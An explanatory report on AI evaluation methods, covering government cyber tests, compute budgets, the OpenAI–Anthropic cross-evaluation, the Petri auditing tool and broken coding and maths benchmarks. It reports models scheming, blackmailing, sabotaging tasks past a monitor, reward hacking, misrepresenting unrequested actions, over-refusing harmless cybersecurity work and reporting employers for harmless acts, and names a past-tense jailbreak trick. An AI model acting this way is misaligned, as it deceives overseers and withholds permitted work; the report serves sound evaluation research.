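AISI and its American counterpart have also tested models together, starting with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they tested before release in late 2024. Their assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 23 July 2026, one week after the model. NIST reports results on two main tests. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. ExploitBench consists of 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code they chose, on an average of 20 of the 41,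 while Kimi K3 did so on none.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. This proves that the model can do it, but its success rate remains very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 45%. The network also had no active defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker. The institutes ran the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, so the gap is in maximum capability, not in what an ordinary user of each model could achieve.

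The joint report doesn't identify which institute ran which test. It shows that the two governments were willing to publish a common assessment, but it doesn't provide two independent measurements. Its speed may be its most useful feature. A former State Department official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department officials hesitated.

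Two separate studies of GLM-5.2 come closer to a check on reproducibility. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which is a lag of about four months. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and another open model were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The findings agree only roughly, and the studies may have shared some tasks. The two institutes might also report different scores on the same test, even if they agree on the lag.

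### How computing budgets change the result

The joint exercise found that a larger token limit made almost no difference, though Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for better models. Larger limits soon began to matter. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, frontier models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. An average run with the 50-million limit cost around $10, but repeating such runs over many tasks makes large limits expensive.

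Longer tasks require more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest ones first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents use thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14. The higher limit also made the measured trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. An institute that used a lower token limit would therefore report weaker models and slower progress than one that used a higher limit.

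The effect depends on the kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with higher compute limits than evaluators usually set. The table shows the average gain in percentage points, except in the last row, which uses HealthBench's own scoring points.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain |
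|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains were small partly because the starting token limits were already high. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the limit rises from a much lower starting point of one million tokens to ten million. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

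A model's score depends on the feedback it gets as well as the number of tokens it can use. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers on Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions raised the score by 25.2 points if the model was told each time whether it was right, and by 9.3 if it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but not for someone answering a medical question with no way to check. Two institutes using the same questions and token limit could therefore get very different scores if only one of them gave feedback.

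Evaluators can compare results from runs with different token budgets if they record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. One long run then shows what would have happened under every smaller limit, provided the agent doesn't pace itself according to the limit. An institute that stopped at ten million tokens can therefore compare its results with the first ten million tokens of another institute's longer runs. Plotting the score against tokens used also shows whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues treat a score as having levelled off when it rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, doubling the budget would add less than about 0.3 points.

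### What the written guidance covers

The network published its first best-practice document in July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, the guide to automated benchmarks that CAISI drafted and released for public comment. Neither document is binding, and NIST links CAISI's work to the development of voluntary standards.

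The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes three principles for designing a test from NIST AI 800-2: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and the cost should be proportionate. It asks evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, to check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample, and to report uncertainty. It also asks them to run each question several times, because a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, and to record which company hosted the model, since hosts may run the same model in compressed or faulty form.

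As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final score. This is hard to apply to small sets of agent tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score. With ten tasks and a 20% success rate, the standard error could be as high as 13 points. The network acknowledges that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage. An evaluator with only 40 tasks would probably do better to tune on a different benchmark, although settings that suit one benchmark may not suit another.

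The document doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards or propensities, or studies of how much a model helps people, which together make up much of what governments most want to know about dangerous models. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, among other sources, on scaffolds, sandboxes and the reliability of agents. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it gives no rule for how closely two institutes' scores should match before one can use the other's. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, says that evaluations should be repeatable "in principle" and that reports should let others replicate the results. But members hadn't agreed on how flexible a common report template should be, or on how much evaluators should disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities.

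Members have since published separate proposals on some of these questions. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods, except where details could help attackers or contaminate a test. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to identify the decision the test will inform, then run a cheap version, and test further only if that version finds something. The network plans to agree on further practices, particularly for agents.

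## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, the competing developers OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house alignment tests on models the other had already released. Both published their findings on 27 August. Most of the tests measured the models' propensity for behaviour such as helping criminals, flattering users or deceiving a supervisor.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the same six models for Anthropic and reported the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can do this too, but users can switch it off.

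Both companies ran their tests through the public API, which any paying programmer can use to call a model. The results therefore apply to the models and not to ChatGPT or the Claude app, which add their own instructions and filters. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the filters wouldn't interrupt the tests. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. The companies showed each other their results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

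### The tests and their main results

OpenAI ran four kinds of test. Some checked whether a model obeys its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) when a user tries to override it. In one of these, the system prompt contained a password and users tried to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores.

Jailbreak tests measured how well the models resisted tricks for getting forbidden answers. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or by asking how people did something in the past. The Claude models were most vulnerable to the past-tense trick, which o3 resisted better. Other tests checked for hallucinations, or invented facts, by asking the models factual questions without web access.

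Finally, OpenAI and Apollo Research built 13 scenarios that tempted agents to scheme, for example to claim falsely that they had finished an impossible programming task. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times, and o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall. OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed, because the average scheming rate can mislead. A model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the others averages 7.7%, and so does a model that schemes in 7.7% of the runs of every scenario.

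Anthropic relied mainly on an auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The agent played users and simulated whole workplaces. A Claude model graded about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and the scores combine both sets. The grader could not see which model it was grading unless that model named itself.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with making drugs or planning attacks when the system prompt encouraged them to cooperate, usually after a simple request. Opus 4 gave some of the same help but took more persuading, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious. Every model except o3 struggled with sycophancy, or agreeing too much with the user. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient's increasingly implausible story that an oncologist was poisoning them.

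A separate set of scenarios gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone. o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to change the scenario for these two models, so their figures aren't comparable with the other models'. Bowman and colleagues concluded that none of the six models was "egregiously misaligned".

### Refusing to answer and answering wrongly

The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions, so they rarely stated anything false. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused much less often, which led to more right answers and more wrong ones.

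If a model refuses a share *r* of questions and answers the rest with accuracy *a*, it gets (1 − *r*)*a* of all questions right and (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) wrong. On entertainment and music, Opus 4 refused 62% of questions and got half of the questions it answered right, which makes 19 right and 19 wrong per 100 questions. Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got a quarter of those it answered right, which makes about 5 right and 14 wrong.

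Whether a model should refuse more depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal none, and a wrong answer costs *c* points, the model's average score is

(1 − *r*) × [*a* − *c*(1 − *a*)].

Answering is worthwhile only if *a* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The model needs to be right more than half the time if a wrong answer loses one point, and more than three quarters of the time if it loses three.

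On one of the two factual tests, OpenAI found that o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. The term in square brackets is then the same for all three, so the ranking depends only on whether it is positive. o3 ranks above the Claude models if the penalty for a wrong answer is small, and below them if it is large.

OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models are aware of their own uncertainty. The ratio is only weak evidence for this. A model that refused exactly the questions it would have got wrong would be right whenever it answered, but the Claude models were no more accurate than o3 on the questions they attempted. Perhaps they knew fewer of the answers, or refused many questions they could have answered correctly.

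In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, o3 refused the most, with inappropriate refusals in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of refusal. Claude declined to state facts it was unsure of, while o3 declined harmless work that resembled something dangerous, often in cybersecurity.

### Whether the scores are comparable

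Neither company claimed to have made an exact comparison. Each knew its own models better and had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in them. Tests developed this way can make a rival's model look better than it is. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, independently of each other. If a tester collects prompts that A failed on and tries them on both models, A fails every time and B only 10% of the time, although they are equally robust.

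The bias in the exchange was probably much smaller than this. But OpenAI's red-teamers found the prompts for one test by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then reused them on the others. The Claude models slightly outperformed o3 on that test, which is weak evidence that they are better at following system prompts. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios have the opposite bias because its researchers designed them around Claude's known problems.

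Testing a rival's models with software they weren't built for can make them look worse. In most of its tests, Anthropic used a text-only scaffold built for Claude instead of OpenAI's own mechanism for calling tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In another test, agents had to sabotage a task without a monitoring model noticing, and Claude succeeded much more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences in general capability under their set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

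Using identical settings doesn't always make a test fair. OpenAI's API has an extra level of instructions that Claude's lacks, called the developer message. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison to keep the settings the same, which removed a protection that companies can use in practice. In a test where a maths tutor must not give away the answer, adding the developer message raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. The two reports also used different settings for Claude, with reasoning usually on in OpenAI's tests and off in Anthropic's main audit. This matters because Opus 4 did worse on OpenAI's scheming tests with reasoning on.

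Errors by automated graders added to these problems. OpenAI's main jailbreak score is the average of 1 − badness over the worst tenth of attempts, where badness is the grader's rating of the reply. Suppose a model resists every attempt, but the grader wrongly gives 5% of its replies the maximum badness of 1. Averaged over all attempts, the score would be 0.95, but the errors make up half of the worst tenth, so the score falls to 0.5. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

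Broad patterns that appear in both companies' tests are more credible than the scores. OpenAI found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models, and Anthropic, using different prompts and a different grader, found the same two models especially willing to help with misuse. Findings that go against a company's interest also deserve extra weight, such as Anthropic's conclusion that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. That conclusion depended partly on the method, since o3 was no better than the Claude models when Anthropic used a second auditing agent, which chose its own scenarios.

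### Petri, a tool for rerunning such tests

Bowman and colleagues expected direct exchanges to remain a small part of safety testing, because they require a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would be easier to scale. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that developed out of its auditing agents and runs on Inspect.

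A Petri audit involves three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The researcher first writes the auditor a short instruction in ordinary language. The researcher might ask it to pose as a hospital administrator whose files show that managers shut down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments. The auditor writes a system prompt, invents tools and starts a conversation with the target. If the target opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents. It can also rewind the conversation to try another approach. The judge then picks out relevant passages from the transcript and scores it on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.

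Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a trial on 14 models with 111 instructions. Five models from three companies took turns as auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Anthropic says researchers can use the same instructions to approximately recreate its results from the exchange.

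Using several judges helped reveal bias. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models were closer to theirs. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic had used only Claude models as judges. Scores also varied when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores was usually 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

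Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same set of instructions. If only 10 of the 111 instructions give a model reason to deceive, one that deceives at every opportunity still averages only about 0.09 for deception on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding more such instructions would raise the score even if the model stayed the same.

Reading the transcripts can be more informative. Petri's users found that models sometimes reported their fictional employers to outsiders for harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the sea. The models seemed to be responding partly to the story's narrative pattern rather than to any real wrongdoing.

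Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the set to 181 instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them. Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI tested Sonnet 4.5 with an early version and later made the tool a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

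Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, with the third version so that others would see the tool's results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that tests models inside the coding programs their developers sell, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. OpenAI's models therefore don't have to work in a scaffold built for Claude, but the scores depend on each developer's scaffold as well as its model.

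Real system prompts, tools and code also make audits harder to tell apart from ordinary use, which matters because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that these materials raised Petri's "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%. Most of the audits were evidently still distinguishable from real use.

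### Talks about a second exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published a second exchange by December 2026, although The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they came close to agreeing on one. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described talks still under way on a binding contract that would give each company API access to the other's commercial models. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting, so this account is weak evidence about why the talks ended.

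Under the terms Rai reports, neither company would keep the other's data after testing. That would protect the developers, but if a grader later proved faulty, nobody could rescore the deleted transcripts.

Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI and Anthropic helped found in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier AI. This kind of agreement is well suited to urgent warnings, such as news of an attack that works on several companies' models. It is less useful for finding faults that a developer has missed or would rather not mention, because it doesn't let competitors test the model themselves.

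Independent companies can test competing developers' models without the developers having to test each other's. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the start-up Gray Swan on reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. But it is not fully independent of developers, because it also develops safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it assesses.

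### Obstacles between competitors

A company that tests a rival's model learns about the model's capabilities and the weak points in its safeguards, which developers normally protect as trade secrets. This was less of a problem in the 2025 tests because anyone could already pay to use the models. It would be a much bigger problem with unreleased models, but testing those would also be more useful because the developer could still delay the release.

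Developers also worry about distillation, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A promise not to retain data addresses this worry but is hard to verify. Commercial disputes can also interfere with this testing. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon after the 2025 tests because of a disagreement over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

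Security becomes more important as models improve. A developer may have to relax its filters for a safety test, and the resulting transcripts can contain working instructions for an attack. Anthropic removed such details from its published examples. If a model could break into company networks, unfiltered access to it would itself be dangerous, and sharing that access with a rival would mean it could also leak through the rival's staff or computers.

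Competition law is a concern because the testers are two of the largest sellers in the market. Publishing test results on released products seems to carry relatively little legal risk, since customers benefit from the results. An agreement to delay any model that fails the other company's tests would be riskier because it could restrict supply, even if the motive was safety. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could make it harder for smaller developers to compete, without making the models much safer. A standards body like the one the companies now plan could reduce the risk to smaller developers if it admitted them on equal terms.

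Testing by rivals could also add to a company's legal liability, because a rival's warning about a fault could become evidence in court if the company releases the model anyway. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said "the liability in that case would be enormous", according to Ehsan. A company's own tests can create the same kind of evidence, but it has more control over what they cover and who sees the results. Ehsan argues that a voluntary scheme therefore puts the companies that join at a disadvantage, and that a rule for every developer would remove that disadvantage.

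Each company also has a commercial reason to publicise the other's faults. The prospect of the same treatment in return discourages exaggeration, but it also gives both companies a reason to be too gentle. Criticism in the 2025 exchange was less damaging to OpenAI because it had launched GPT-5 earlier in August and could describe improvements on several of the problems Anthropic had found.

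## Benchmarks that many developers report, and the errors found in them

Developers rarely test each other's models, so most comparisons between companies rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that each company can run itself. A fault in a popular benchmark therefore affects many companies' results. In 2026, auditors found serious faults in the well-known benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath.

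### How SWE-bench scores a task

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers have since dealt with. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the developers' fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests that will grade it.

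The grader runs two groups of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as expected. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether the model solved the problem. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the model broke anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

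However, the projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue describes a setting that the software ignores. The hidden test requires a warning in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the model never sees.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench as one of several tests of how well a model can act on its own, as part of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Impossible tasks would make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was. OpenAI worked with the researchers who built SWE-bench to have 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if even one found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or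 so and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose on tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers removed many impossible tasks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Developers came to report SWE-bench Verified scores routinely when announcing new models. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks.

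In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details the issue didn't mention. One task is to make a program read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data it handles. The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for requirements the issue didn't mention. One issue in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

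The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are a common reason for such failures. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If the 362 tasks outside the audit were sound, a model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Those 362 tasks could still have tests so lax that a wrong fix passes, which an audit of tasks that a model fails is unlikely to find.

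OpenAI also found contamination. The tasks come from public code that developers commonly use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting added in a later version of Django, a web framework. The tests required this setting, but the issue didn't ask for it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the field had gained in six months, though older models may have solved some of them too.

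To look for contamination in other companies' models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifying number, reproduced the fix down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5 could see the correct fixes and could have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for hints. The results are good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the answers. But OpenAI published only examples, not the share of tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can use the audit to correct the scores.

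OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

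This estimate covers the whole public set, unlike the 59.4%. It may be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The faults included the two kinds found in SWE-bench Verified, as well as misleading instructions and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose them in only 4.1%.

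### What broken tasks do to a score

Let *b* be the share of broken tasks, *q* the model's success rate on sound tasks and *g* its success rate on broken ones. Its score is

(1 − *b*)*q* + *bg*.

Suppose 30% of tasks are broken and no model can pass them, so *b* = 0.3 and *g* = 0. A perfect model then scores 70%. Model A, which solves 97% of the sound tasks, scores 67.9%, and model B, which solves 90%, scores 63%. B fails more than three times as often as A on sound tasks, but their published failure rates are 37% and 32.1%. If B also saw some of the answers in training and passes 20% of the broken tasks, its score rises to 69%, which is higher than A's even though A solves more of the sound tasks.

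Broken tasks are also easier to overlook while models are weak. If a model solves 20% of the sound tasks, the broken ones cause about a third of its failures, compared with 93% for model A. A benchmark with many broken tasks therefore saturates well below 100%, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Anyone who doesn't know about the faults could mistake this plateau for a limit on what AI can do.

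The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, above the 70% ceiling implied by the simplest version of this example. Lax tests explain part of the difference, since models can pass them. But the agents counted 23.3% of tasks as having mainly other faults, which would still put the ceiling at 76.7%. The best model must therefore have passed at least about 26 of those tasks. Either their faults were less serious than they looked, or the model guessed or remembered requirements that the instructions left out.

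### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them secret. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a grader checks that answer against the answer key. Tiers 1 to 3 contain most of the problems, and Tier 4 has the hardest.

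When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On 12 June, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

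GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4 on the old version of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the corrected version, it solved 82.5% and 58.5%, as Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The formula accounts for nearly all of the change. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so *b* is about 0.43. If the model solved 82.5% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones, it would have scored about 47% on the old version, close to the actual 50%. The same calculation for Tier 4 gives 36%, against an actual 38%. The match may be partly luck, because the corrected problems may not be as hard as the others and Epoch may have changed the test settings.

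The errors had also affected a forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted 165 problems that some model had solved at least once, out of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch estimated that further attempts would bring this to at most 70%. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach for current models. But if 43% of the 290 were faulty, only about 166 were sound, and models had already solved almost that many. Errors in the benchmark may therefore explain most of the problems that models had not solved.

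Epoch reports that the ranking of models hardly changed, so the old version was still useful for comparing them. It was much less useful for judging how close they were to solving every problem. On the day Epoch released the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which left little room for the benchmark to measure further progress.

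### AILuminate, a safety benchmark built by a consortium

Unlike SWE-bench and FrontierMath, which measure capability, AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Researchers from universities and civil society built it with technical staff from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, released it in December 2024. The consortium also runs MLPerf, a set of widely used tests of computing speed.

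The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard in three groups. Physical hazards include violent crime, non-physical hazards include defamation, and contextual hazards include specialised advice on matters such as health. Each language has 12,000 public practice prompts, which developers can use to improve their systems, and 12,000 hidden prompts for the official test. A group of language models fine-tuned for the task checks which replies break the benchmark's written rules.

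MLCommons then compares the share of bad replies with that of a reference model, a composite of the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

| Grade | Share of bad replies |
|---|---|
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | less than 0.5 times the reference |
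| Excellent | less than 0.1% of all replies |

If the reference model gives bad replies to 2% of prompts, a system that gives them to 1.8% is rated Good. If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference model with a rate of 1%, the same system drops to Fair even though it hasn't changed. A buyer can use the grades to choose between products but can't tell from a grade of Good how often a chatbot will do harm.

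"Excellent" is the only grade with a fixed threshold. It requires fewer than 12 bad replies to the 12,000 hidden prompts, so whether a system earns it depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe system would be marked as giving about 120 bad replies and would miss the top grade.

Version 1.1 of the safety test added French in February 2025, and MLCommons has since extended the test to Chinese. The test uses only single exchanges, so it misses harm that builds up over a long conversation. MLCommons' overview page still lists a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks as a draft, version 0.5, although MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for early 2026. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models in that test did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test.

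MLCommons publishes the safety grades itself, whereas SWE-bench scores often come from the developers' own announcements. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that MLCommons had tested 109 models across the AILuminate tests by 2026. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, also reports, from these results, that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good.

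### Public and hidden test sets

Anyone can inspect a public test set and its answers, so outsiders could verify OpenAI's complaint about "get_annotation" by reading the test. But this openness also makes contamination more likely, as OpenAI had warned about SWE-bench in 2024.

Hidden sets reduce this risk, but users have to trust whoever holds them. For example, OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and owns the 300 problems it first commissioned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and most of the solutions, and Epoch disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced its model o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that OpenAI's promise not to train on the material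 was only verbal.

Epoch withholds some solutions from OpenAI to check whether having the others gives OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it didn't have. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, but 53 withheld solutions are too few to rule out a large advantage in Tiers 1 to 3, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 25 percentage points.

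AILuminate's design allows a much more precise check, because MLCommons could compare each system's rate of bad replies on the practice prompts with its rate on the hidden ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set and a rate around 2%, a gap of about 0.4 percentage points would be noticeable, provided the two sets are equally difficult. A larger gap would suggest that the developer had trained the system on the practice prompts without making it safer in general.

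Hiding a question doesn't guarantee that its solution is new. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. Epoch AI also has a separate collection of unsolved problems, which has no answer key to leak. It removes a problem once someone solves it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. This approach works only where a computer can check a proposed solution without already knowing the answer, and it doesn't produce a percentage score for comparing models.

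Governments also want hidden tests. In October 2026, Scale AI presented DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI, since renamed CAISSI. Scale keeps the data private to avoid contamination, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models got about 67% right, but outsiders can't tell how many of the remaining answers were marked wrong because of faulty questions. Experts also wrote and reviewed FrontierMath, and its errors lowered one model's score from about 82% to 50%.

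### Who finds the errors and who repairs them

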